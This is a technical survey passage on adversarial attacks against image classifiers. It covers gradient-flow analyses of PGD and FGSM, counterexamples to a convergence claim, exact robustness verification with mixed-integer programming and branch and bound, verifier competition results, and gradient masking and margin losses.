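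Frank-Wolfe also gives a test of whether an attack could still make progress, and the test takes little computation. The linearised loss can rise by at most ε‖g‖q − g·δ from the current point, where g is the gradient at x + δ. If the loss is concave, the attack gap cannot exceed this bound. A network's loss is generally not concave, so a bound of zero means only that no small allowed move raises the loss at first order. PGD stops moving under the same condition, so Frank-Wolfe can also get stuck at local peaks, even though it avoids the projection.

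### Haldar and Song's projected gradient flow

If each step is α times the gradient itself, the steps merge into gradient flow as α shrinks towards zero, and the velocity of this flow is the gradient. Haldar and Song add the ball to it:

dδ/dt = P(δ)g(δ),

where g(δ) is the gradient of the loss at x + δ and P is a projection that depends on where δ is. Inside the ball, P changes nothing. On the surface of an ℓ2 ball, it removes the part of the gradient that points straight out of or into the ball and keeps the part along the surface. At δ = (1, 0) on the unit circle, for example, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes a velocity of (0, 4). On the surface of an ℓ∞ ball, P sets the velocity of every pixel that has reached its limit to zero, while the others keep following their own gradient entries.

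The loss never falls along this path, because its rate of change is g·Pg, the squared length of Pg. The motion stops where the gradient is zero or has no component along the surface.

Haldar and Song's equation doesn't match PGD at the surface of the ball. For ℓ∞, the equation keeps a pixel at its limit once it gets there, even if the gradient later turns inwards. In the two-pixel example above, the gradient at zero is (1, 0.01), so the flow starts almost straight to the right, and the first pixel reaches its limit of 1 while the second is still at about 0.05. The second pixel then climbs to 1. Once it has passed 0.71, lowering the first pixel would raise the loss, but the equation holds the first pixel at 1. The flow ends at (1, 1), where the loss is 1.51, although this point isn't a local maximum. PGD can move the first pixel back inwards, because clipping cancels only moves out of the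 ball. To describe PGD, the equation should remove only the outward part of the gradient.

The flow can also stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still curves upwards in some directions. To prevent this, Haldar and Song add a small push near each saddle point, along the direction in which the loss curves upwards most. The push fades smoothly to zero at a chosen distance from the saddle. It deflects a path heading exactly for the saddle, but the flow can still stop nearby, because on one side of the saddle the gradient and the push point in opposite directions and cancel somewhere. A different set of starting points leads to this new stopping point. This matters little in practice, because for typical saddles those starting points fill none of the ball's volume.

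Attackers don't know where a deep network's saddle points are, so Haldar and Song suggest random noise as a practical substitute for the push. They say PGD already has this noise because it processes data in random batches. Random batches do add noise during training, but during an attack the weights are fixed, and an image's gradient normally doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The randomness in PGD comes from the starting point.

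Haldar and Song then recover known attacks by replacing the continuous flow with finite steps. Steps along the gradient, each followed by a projection, give the ℓ2 form of PGD. Replacing the gradient with its sign gives the ℓ∞ form, and a single signed step of size ε gives FGSM. Signed steps follow a different path from gradient steps, so the signed version does not converge to the flow as the step size goes to zero, although Haldar and Song state that it does.

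### Signed steps follow a different path

Gradient flow moves each pixel at a speed proportional to its gradient entry, while signed steps move every pixel with a non-zero entry at the same speed. If the gradient is (4, 1), gradient flow travels four units to the right for each unit up, and signed steps travel along the diagonal. Making the signed steps smaller does not change their direction.

For a linear loss, both paths end at the same corner of the ℓ∞ ball. They can separate for good when the loss curves. Consider

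L(δ) = 2δ₁ + δ₂(0.1 − δ₁) + δ₂²

with an ℓ∞ radius of 1. The gradient at zero is (2, 0.1). Signed steps climb the diagonal to (1, 1), where the loss is 2.1. Gradient flow raises the first pixel much faster than the second, and as soon as δ₁ is large enough, the slope for the second pixel turns negative. The flow ends at (1, −1), with a loss of 3.9. Both corners are local maxima. Gradient flow does better here, but adding 0.95δ₂³ to the loss leaves the two destinations as they are and reverses the ranking, with 3.05 for the signed path and 2.95 for gradient flow. So neither path is the better attack in general.

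In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) worked out what signed steps converge to. They consider curves that raise the loss as fast as possible under a speed limit of 1, which they call ∞-curves of maximal slope. The velocity of such a curve has norm at most 1, and the loss rises along it at a rate of at least ‖g‖q, the dual norm of the gradient g. By Hölder's inequality, no curve within the speed limit can raise the loss faster. The paper states all this in terms of lowering the negative of the loss.

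The ∞ in this name refers to the limit of p-curves of maximal slope as p grows, not to the ℓ∞ norm. Mathematicians had already studied p-curves, whose speed in the Euclidean case is ‖g‖2^(1/(p−1)). For p = 2 the speed equals the length of the gradient, which gives ordinary gradient flow. As p grows, the exponent goes to zero and the speed goes to 1 wherever the gradient is non-zero. For example, with the loss −δ²/2 and a start at δ = 1, ordinary gradient flow follows e^(−t) and approaches the peak at 0 but never reaches it, while the ∞-curve follows 1 − t, reaches the peak at time 1 and stops there.

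The exponent thus determines the speed of the curve, and the norm used to measure velocity determines its direction. With the ℓ2 norm, the ∞-curve inside the ball follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed. With the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel moves at full speed in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the curve follows a different path.

If a pixel's gradient entry is zero, any velocity between −1 and 1 is equally good for it. The law of motion therefore gives a set of allowed velocities instead of a single one:

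dδ/dt ∈ argmax of v·g(δ) over all v with ‖v‖p ≤ 1.

This is a differential inclusion, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a set of allowed velocities. Signed steps that follow a ridge show why a set is needed. For the loss δ₁ − (δ₂ − δ₁/2)², signed steps from zero raise the first pixel every time and the second pixel every other time, so they trace a staircase along the line δ₂ = δ₁/2. As the steps shrink, the staircase approaches that line, along which the second pixel moves half as fast as the first. The sign function never gives a velocity of one half, but the inclusion allows it because the second gradient entry is zero on the ridge.

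The Euler method is the simplest way to follow such a law numerically. It takes an allowed velocity at the current point, moves at that velocity for a time α, and repeats. For the ℓ∞ norm, each Euler step is a signed gradient step, and FGSM is a single step of length ε.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Weigand and colleagues proved two convergence results for losses whose gradient is Lipschitz, a condition that excludes ReLU networks. The first holds for every ℓp norm, but only until the attack has travelled a total distance of ε. Up to that point the attack cannot leave the ball, so projection has no effect. The second holds for any length of time, but only for ℓ∞ with clipping after each step. In both results, for some sequence of ever smaller step sizes, the attack's position at every time t converges to the position of an ∞-curve of maximal slope at that time.

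The second proof depends on the shape of the ℓ∞ ball. The points reachable in one step and the allowed perturbations form two cubes with parallel sides. The attacker can therefore treat each pixel separately, and clipping a signed step gives the best point in the cubes' overlap for the linearised loss. In this limit, a pixel at the edge of its allowed range stays there only as long as the gradient points outwards.

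The ℓ2 ball lacks this property. Suppose the ball has radius 1, the current perturbation is (1, 0), the gradient points along (1, 1) and the step size is 0.1. Taking the step and then projecting gives about (0.998, 0.066). The best point that is both in the ball and within 0.1 of the current perturbation is (0.995, 0.100), so the projected step covers only two thirds of the distance. In this example both points lie in the same direction along the circle, and the projected step is mainly slower. Still, the argument for ℓ∞ does not apply to ℓ2, and Weigand and colleagues leave ℓ2 with an active projection to a more refined analysis.

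The theorems are stated for "some sequence" of step sizes because there may be several limit curves. For example, if the loss depends only on the first of two pixels and increases with it, the paths (t, 0) and (t, t) are both ∞-curves of maximal slope, since the second pixel can change in any way within the speed limit. When the curve from a given start is unique, every sequence of shrinking steps converges to it.

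The theorems give no convergence rate, so they do not show how small α must be. They also prove convergence only over fixed, finite stretches of time, which does not by itself determine where the attack ends up if it runs indefinitely.

Weigand and colleagues illustrate the limit in two dimensions with a small network trained on 1,000 points from the two-moons data set, whose two classes form interlocking crescents. The attack starts at (0.1, 0.55), where the network's output for the correct class is about 0.97, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.2. They ran iterative FGSM with step sizes of 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001, and compared it with a scheme that searches at each step for the highest actual loss within distance α instead of using the gradient. They ran this inner search with 30 randomly moving particles to keep it from getting stuck on a local peak.

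They then measured the largest distance between the two paths, averaged over 50 starting points, for a ReLU network and for a network with GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The distance shrank to zero with the step size for both networks, and faster for GeLU. The theorems don't cover ReLU, so that result is mildly encouraging for the networks people actually use, although the experiment used only two dimensions, far fewer than 3,072.

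Weigand and colleagues suspect that the search scheme, not FGSM, causes the slower convergence for ReLU. Their example starts from zero with the loss δ₂ + max(δ₁, 0.1). The gradient there is (0, 1), so the limiting path goes straight up. A search with steps longer than 0.1 reaches past the kink at δ₁ = 0.1, where moving right also increases the loss, so it jumps diagonally.

As α shrinks, the search scheme therefore loses the ability to find points of higher loss beyond a dip. With α = ε, its first step searches the whole ball and is the exact pointwise attack. Smaller steps make PGD approximate the path more accurately, but they don't bring the end of the path closer to the maximum.

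### Why the path can miss the maximum

In their Theorem 2.1, Haldar and Song also claim that their flow, with deflection at saddle points, ends at the best pointwise attack. They assume that the loss is twice continuously differentiable almost everywhere and has finitely many critical points (points where the gradient is zero). Each critical point must be non-degenerate, meaning that the loss has non-zero curvature there in every principal direction, and any two must be at least ε apart.

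The proof shows that the endpoint is a local maximum of the loss. No allowed direction raises the loss at first order, by the first-order conditions, and the loss curves downwards in the allowed directions where the first-order change is zero, by the second-order condition. The endpoint is then described as optimal, but the proof does not compare it with distant parts of the ball.

A loss with one input is enough to refute the theorem. Let the slope be

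L′(δ) = (δ² − 0.09)e^(10δ),

with a start at δ = 0 and ε = 0.5. Integrating gives L(δ) = e^(10δ)(0.1δ² − 0.02δ − 0.007) plus a constant. The slope is zero only at −0.3 and 0.3. It is negative between them and positive outside them, so −0.3 is a local maximum and 0.3 a local minimum. At the start the slope is −0.09, and the flow moves left until it stops at −0.3, where the loss is about 0.007 higher than at the start. At δ = 0.5 the loss is about 1.19 higher, or more than 160 times the gain.

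The example meets every condition of the theorem. The loss is smooth, and both critical points are non-degenerate and 0.6 apart, which is more than ε. A function of one variable has no saddle points of the kind that Haldar and Song deflect, so the deflection does not apply.

FGSM jumps to −0.5 here and gains about 0.007, roughly as much as the flow, so comparing one step with many would suggest that no larger gain is possible. The Frank-Wolfe test gives zero at −0.3. Even an exact search within each step ends at −0.3 if the steps are 0.38 or shorter, because they don't reach far enough past the dip on the right.

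A stronger separation condition would not make the theorem true. The earlier two-pixel loss with the added term 0.95δ₂³ has a single critical point, far outside the ball, but gradient flow still ends at the lower of two corners. Assuming a concave loss would be enough, because every local maximum would then be global. For general losses, the proof shows at most that the flow reaches a local maximum, and only if the equation lets pixels leave the surface again.

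Restarts usually solve the one-input example. Starts between 0.3 and 0.5 lead to the true maximum, and they make up a fifth of the ball, so at least one of ten random starts succeeds with a probability of 89%. Restarts are much less effective in high dimensions. Suppose that an image has 3,072 pixel values and that the loss is the sum of this one-input loss over all of them. From each random start, about a fifth of the pixel values end at 0.5 and the rest at −0.3. The gain averages about 752, with a standard deviation of 26, while the true maximum is 3,669. Even with 100,000 restarts, an attacker would very probably never see a gain above 900.

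The final losses would cluster tightly, as they did in Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments on real networks, but all would be near a fifth of the possible gain. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their restarts could not rule out isolated, much higher maxima. In this constructed loss, the higher maxima are not isolated, since switching any one pixel from −0.3 to 0.5 leads to a better one. Random starts almost never land near the best maximum because there are so many poor local maxima.

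## Exact computation: gradient attacks against the true maximum

More steps and restarts can only raise the loss an attack has already found. To measure the attack gap, researchers must compute the true maximum or at least prove an upper bound on it. They can do this for small ReLU networks because the network's output is a linear function of its input until some neuron switches on or off. The number of on-off combinations makes the computation difficult for larger networks.

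### Why the maximum is hard to find

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) asked whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. One example is whether any perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball gives a rival class a higher score than the correct one. They argued that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently, and such a method would lead to efficient methods for every problem in NP.

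Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses, so with three clauses its output is 3 exactly when the assignment solves the puzzle.

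Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the part of the network meant to rule these out does not work. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found the error and repaired it with the function |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute and which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables, their network's output is the sum of the |xᵢ − ½| minus a penalty for each clause that is not fully satisfied. With inputs between 0 and 1, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½, so a method that always found the maximum output in a ball would also solve 3-SAT.

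Approximating the maximum is also hard in general. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, although they take the maximum over all inputs instead of over a ball.

These theorems concern the worst case, and the problem can be much easier for a trained network near a particular image. Sälzer and Lange's proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding which neurons are on. Once we know that, the whole network is linear, and linear programming finds the best input efficiently. An exact method therefore has to search over the combinations of on-off states, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ of them.

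### Turning a network into constraints

Consider a two-class network with two inputs and an ℓ∞ radius of 1. Its margin, the rival's score minus the correct class's score, is

m = h₁ + 3h₂ − 3.5, where h₁ = ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(δ₂ − δ₁ − 1).

At δ = (0, 0) only the first neuron is on, so the gradient of the margin is (1, 1). From there, FGSM and PGD both end at (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5 and the prediction is still correct. At (−1, 1) both neurons are on, the margin is 0.5 and the prediction is wrong. PGD from a random start reaches (−1, 1) one time in eight.

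An exact method begins by finding the range of each neuron's input. The first neuron's input, z = δ₁ + δ₂ + 1, lies between −1 and 3. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, then describe the neuron with a switch a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. With these numbers, the constraints are

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + (1 − a), h ≤ 3a, a ∈ {0, 1}.

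If a = 0, the second and fourth constraints force h to be 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the first and third force h = z, and the second then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases h = ReLU(z). For a general range from l to u, the third constraint is h ≤ z − l(1 − a) and the fourth is h ≤ ua.

These constraints, together with the limits on δ, describe the whole network. Maximising the margin under them is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls can be written with linear constraints, but an ℓ2 ball needs a quadratic one.

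A neuron whose range does not include zero needs no switch, because it is always on or always off. One of Tjeng and colleagues' networks for MNIST digits had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them needed a switch within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

### Branch and bound

Even 121 switches have more than 10³⁶ combinations. Branch and bound avoids trying most of them by computing an upper bound for many combinations together. It lets each undecided switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The relaxed problem allows all the values the real network can produce, as well as some it can't, so its maximum is never below the true maximum. For example, at z = 1 the relaxed constraints allow the first neuron any h from 1 to 1.5, although the true value is 1.

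If the upper bound is still above the best margin found, the solver splits the problem in two by fixing a switch and bounds each half separately. This works as follows in the two-neuron network.

| Neurons fixed | Upper bound on the margin | Best margin found so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −0.5, at (1, 1) |
| Second off | −0.5 | −0.5, at (1, 1) |
| Second on | 1.0 | 0.5, at (−1, 1) |
| Second on, first off | −3.5 | 0.5, at (−1, 1) |
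| Both on | 0.5 | 0.5, at (−1, 1) |

The solver can drop the case where the second neuron is off, because no value in it exceeds −0.5. In the other case, the linear program's solution is δ = (−1, 1). Running the real network at this δ gives 0.5, which replaces PGD's result. One more split lowers the upper bound to 0.5, which proves that 0.5 is the maximum. PGD's attack gap in cross-entropy is therefore 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50.

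*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues introduced alongside their proof, as another form of branch and bound. Reluplex lets neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs are not enough.

The running time depends heavily on the radius, since a larger ball lets more neurons switch between active and inactive. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. For one input, proving that no perturbation changed the network's advice took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

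### Proving robustness without finding the maximum

Most verifiers check only whether the prediction can change, which often takes much less work than finding the maximum. In the two-neuron example, a verifier could stop as soon as it reached (−1, 1), because the positive margin there shows that the prediction can change.

Suppose instead that the constant in the margin were −5. The first upper bound would then be −0.5, so the verifier would prove the input robust without any splitting, but it would not compute the exact maximum. PGD would reach a margin of −2 and a loss of 0.13, while the true maximum would be a margin of −1 and a loss of 0.31. PGD would therefore give the correct robust accuracy here but find less than half of the maximum loss.

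With more than two classes, the distinction is sharper because cross-entropy is not a linear function of the scores. A mixed-integer solver can maximise each rival's margin separately, but the maxima may occur at different perturbations, so combining them gives only an upper bound on the loss. A proof of robustness alone gives a very loose bound. With ten classes, it implies that the loss never exceeds ln 10, about 2.3.

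The exact studies below measure gaps in error rates and in distances, so they don't directly give the attack gap in the loss.

### PGD against the exact error rate

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact error rate under ℓ∞ attack for five MNIST networks by determining whether each of the 10,000 test images could be misclassified within the allowed perturbation. Four were small convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss (certified training). The fifth was a fully connected network with 400 ReLUs, trained on PGD attacks. At ε = 0.1, the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores for each kind of network.

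| Training | ε | Error without attack | Error PGD found | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, and can be calculated from the other error rates. PGD's estimate of robust accuracy is close enough for most purposes at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 the estimate is 61% and the true figure is 51%.

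The misses were concentrated among images whose shortest adversarial perturbation was only slightly shorter than ε. For these images, adversarial examples probably fill little of the ball, and few starting points lead to them. But Tjeng and colleagues found that even among images with the same shortest distance, PGD with one random start did worse on the networks trained for larger radii. Training can evidently make adversarial examples harder to reach by following gradients without removing them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to build a network that looks robust when tested with PGD.

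More restarts would probably have found some of the missing examples, so these numbers measure particular runs of PGD and not the best result a gradient attack can achieve.

Tjeng and colleagues also trained the same convolutional architecture on PGD attacks, with an added penalty on large weights. At ε = 0.1, an average of 546 neurons could switch instead of 121, and the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. PGD found an error of 4.10%, and the solver found 4.21%. The solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on some images, so it could prove only that the error was at most 7.21%. PGD therefore underestimated this network's error by between 0.11 and 3.11 percentage points.

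Their largest network, with 107,496 ReLUs, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At a radius of 8/255, PGD found an error of 76.52%, and the true value was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The gap is small partly because the network already misclassified 72.93% of images without an attack, so even the strongest attack could add at most 4.67 percentage points.

### The smallest perturbation

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured distance instead. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients to minimise a perturbation's size plus a penalty for failing to produce a chosen wrong class. For 10 MNIST images and 9 wrong classes each, they started from the attack's result and ran Reluplex repeatedly to narrow down the shortest possible distance to within 0.001.

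The network had three layers of 24 neurons and classified 97% of digits correctly. Even on a network this small, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches. In those 38, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the exact search's averaged 0.038. On a version of the network trained against PGD, 81 searches finished, and the averages were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the exact search. On both networks, the exact search shortened the perturbation by about 12% on average. For ℓ1 on the second network, 64 searches finished, and the average reduction was about 6%.

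Carlini and colleagues read this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks come close to the best possible. That seems fair on average for networks this small, but in many individual cases the shortest perturbation was 30% or 40% shorter than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had first moved away from it and then settled in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before the descent helped little. A small step towards the best perturbation was enough for gradient descent to find it, but an attacker would have to know that perturbation already to take the step.

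An attack that slightly overestimates the shortest adversarial distance can also give the wrong result at a fixed radius. If the shortest adversarial perturbation has size 0.193 and the attack finds only one of size 0.211, then at ε = 0.2 the attack fails and the image wrongly appears robust. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' finding that PGD mostly misses examples near the edge of the ball.

### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

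Both studies are now outdated in speed and scale. Since 2020, an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared problems and equal-cost hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It still uses branch and bound but computes linear bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor, which suits large networks far better than solving a full linear program for every case.

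| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, as in the Reluplex tests | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

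These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a verifier may fail on many of their problems. The VGG-16 set also includes perturbations of a single pixel, which are much easier to check than perturbations of the whole image. The transformers have only two or three layers, and the problems use a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the common 8/255.

A test of six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, all with certified training, is a better guide to what verifiers can finish. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 images per network, and it left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) undecided. For one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, it left 14% undecided, so that network's robust accuracy is known only to lie between 60.3% and 74.6%. At 8/255 it left just over 1% undecided, but the networks tested at that radius classified only 57–58% of images correctly without an attack.

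So verifiers can now compute nearly exact robust accuracy for some networks with millions of parameters, if training made them easy to verify. Measuring PGD's shortfall only on such networks could bias the estimate, in a direction that is hard to predict. Networks with few switching neurons are closer to linear inside the ball, which should help PGD, but Tjeng and colleagues found some of PGD's worst results on these networks.

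A verifier's proof can be wrong, because solvers work with rounded numbers and can contain bugs. One 2026 problem set tests for such errors by hiding adversarial examples that PGD struggles to find. A verifier that reports an input as robust when it has one of these hidden examples has made a mistake. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth.

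For large networks with ordinary training, nobody has an exact error rate to compare PGD with, so researchers can only compare it with stronger attacks or ensembles of attacks.

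## Attack experiments: when the gradient misleads on large networks

To check a gradient attack on a large network, researchers restart PGD from many random points, change the loss it maximizes, or replace the gradient with a random search. Even when all these attacks give similar results, they may have missed the same adversarial examples.

### What agreement among restarts shows

Mądry and colleagues ran the best-known restart experiment on five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The runs reached more than one local maximum, since their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball and the loss dipped between them.

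The simplest explanation is that the ball contains many peaks of similar height and none much higher, but restarts can also cluster well below the maximum. On the constructed loss with 3,072 pixel values, almost every run ends near a fifth of the possible gain. If PGD reaches a much higher peak from only 0.003% of the ball's volume, there is a 5% chance that 100,000 random starts all miss it. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a cube with sides 98.7% as long as the ball's has only 0.003% of its volume, so 100,000 starts can all miss a region that spans most of the ball in every direction.

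Restarts also lowered the measured accuracy more than the clustering suggests. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3, robust accuracy from a single start was 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With 20 restarts, it was 90.4% after 40 steps and 89.3% after 100. A small difference in loss can change the prediction for an image near the decision boundary, and five images are too few to estimate how many such images a test set contains.

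*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, so the attack appeared to have converged. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and measured 52.9%. He tested only 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, but the drop is larger than chance would easily explain.

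All restarts of an attack use the same loss and the same code to compute its gradient. If that gradient is zero or wrong throughout the ball, every restart fails in the same way.

### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design causes it and found three mechanisms.

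| Mechanism | Typical cause | How the attacker gets a useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values | replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | random changes to the input or the network | average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | a long loop that repeatedly processes the input | rewrite the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the loop |

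Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, as do nearby values, so the derivative is zero. FGSM and PGD started from the original image therefore leave the image unchanged. The attacker can instead run the real defence in the forward pass but compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, a perturbation of 0.04 moves the pixel to 0.56, which the defence rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input has changed by 0.1, so in this case the defence has made the perturbation larger.

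Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that had no mathematical guarantee but whose designers claimed they resisted white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits that the original papers had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the original papers had combined with their defences. The two defences without obfuscated gradients, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a related method, kept 47% and 15% accuracy respectively.

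Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradient, beat white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

Each sign shows that an attack has missed adversarial examples that a better attack would find. For example, an attacker with no limit on distortion can replace any image with a picture of something else, so an unlimited attack that fails must be flawed. But a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat the list as a sufficient test, especially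 for defences that add random noise to the network.

### Confident models and vanishing gradients

A model can mask its gradient simply by being very confident. With two classes, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

(1 − P) × (gradient of the rival's score − gradient of the correct score),

where P is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class leads by Δ, then 1 − P = 1/(1 + e^Δ), which shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. The last column of this table shows what happens in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks.

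| Lead Δ | 1 − P | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | accurate |
| 10 | 0.000045 | P − 1 is off by less than 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | P rounds to 1, and the correct score's part disappears |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | the rival's probability also rounds to 0, and the whole gradient is zero |

With exact arithmetic, a small gradient would not hurt a signed attack, because FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD ignore the gradient's size. The damage comes from rounding. Suppose the correct score leads by 20 and has the gradient (3, −1), while the rival's score has the gradient (1, −2). The difference is (−2, −1), so the attacker should lower both pixels by ε, which raises the rival's score relative to the correct one by 3ε if the scores are linear. But the computer rounds the correct score's part to zero and returns a small multiple of (1, −2). The attacker then raises the first pixel and lowers the second,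 which puts the rival ε further behind. This error is easy to miss because the returned gradient isn't zero.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse such errors and reduce them by rescaling the scores. Before each step they multiply all scores by t/Δ, which changes the lead from Δ to t, and treat this factor as a constant when differentiating. They choose the t that maximises the useful part of the gradient, because this minimises the worst-case rounding error relative to that part. They call the resulting loss T-MIFPE, after an earlier loss, MIFPE, that always used t = 1.

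With two classes, the size of the useful part is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. Rescaling a lead of 20 to this value enlarges the gradient by a factor of almost seven million. The fixed choice t = 1 reaches 97% of the peak, so the value of t from the new theory can improve on it only slightly. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the results for the two losses never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

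### Margin losses and what they fix

A simpler way to avoid saturation is to leave out the softmax function. The Carlini-Wagner loss, also called the margin loss, is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Its gradient does not contain the factor 1 − P, so high confidence alone can't make it vanish. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

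Suppose the scores are (6, 4, 1) and the first class is correct. The margin is −2, the DLR is −0.4 and the cross-entropy is 0.13. Multiplying all scores by 10 does not change any prediction, but the margin becomes −20 and the cross-entropy falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹. The DLR stays at −0.4. A defender could therefore weaken an attack based on cross-entropy by multiplying the scores, but this would have no effect on the DLR.

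Yu and colleagues compared the losses by running 100 gradient steps with each. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, used at least 4,900 steps. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pre-training | 57.07% | 56.27% | 57.07% | 55.09% | 54.92% |
| TRADES, which keeps outputs similar under attack | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
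| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA, which enlarges the distance to the nearest error | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

PGD on cross-entropy doubled the apparent robustness of the level-set network, and replacing only the loss corrected this. On 13 of the 15 networks, cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by only 1.2 to 3.4 points relative to AutoAttack. T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 networks with a fraction of the computation. But on the MMA network its estimate was still 7.3 points too high, so gradient steps on these losses missed many of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

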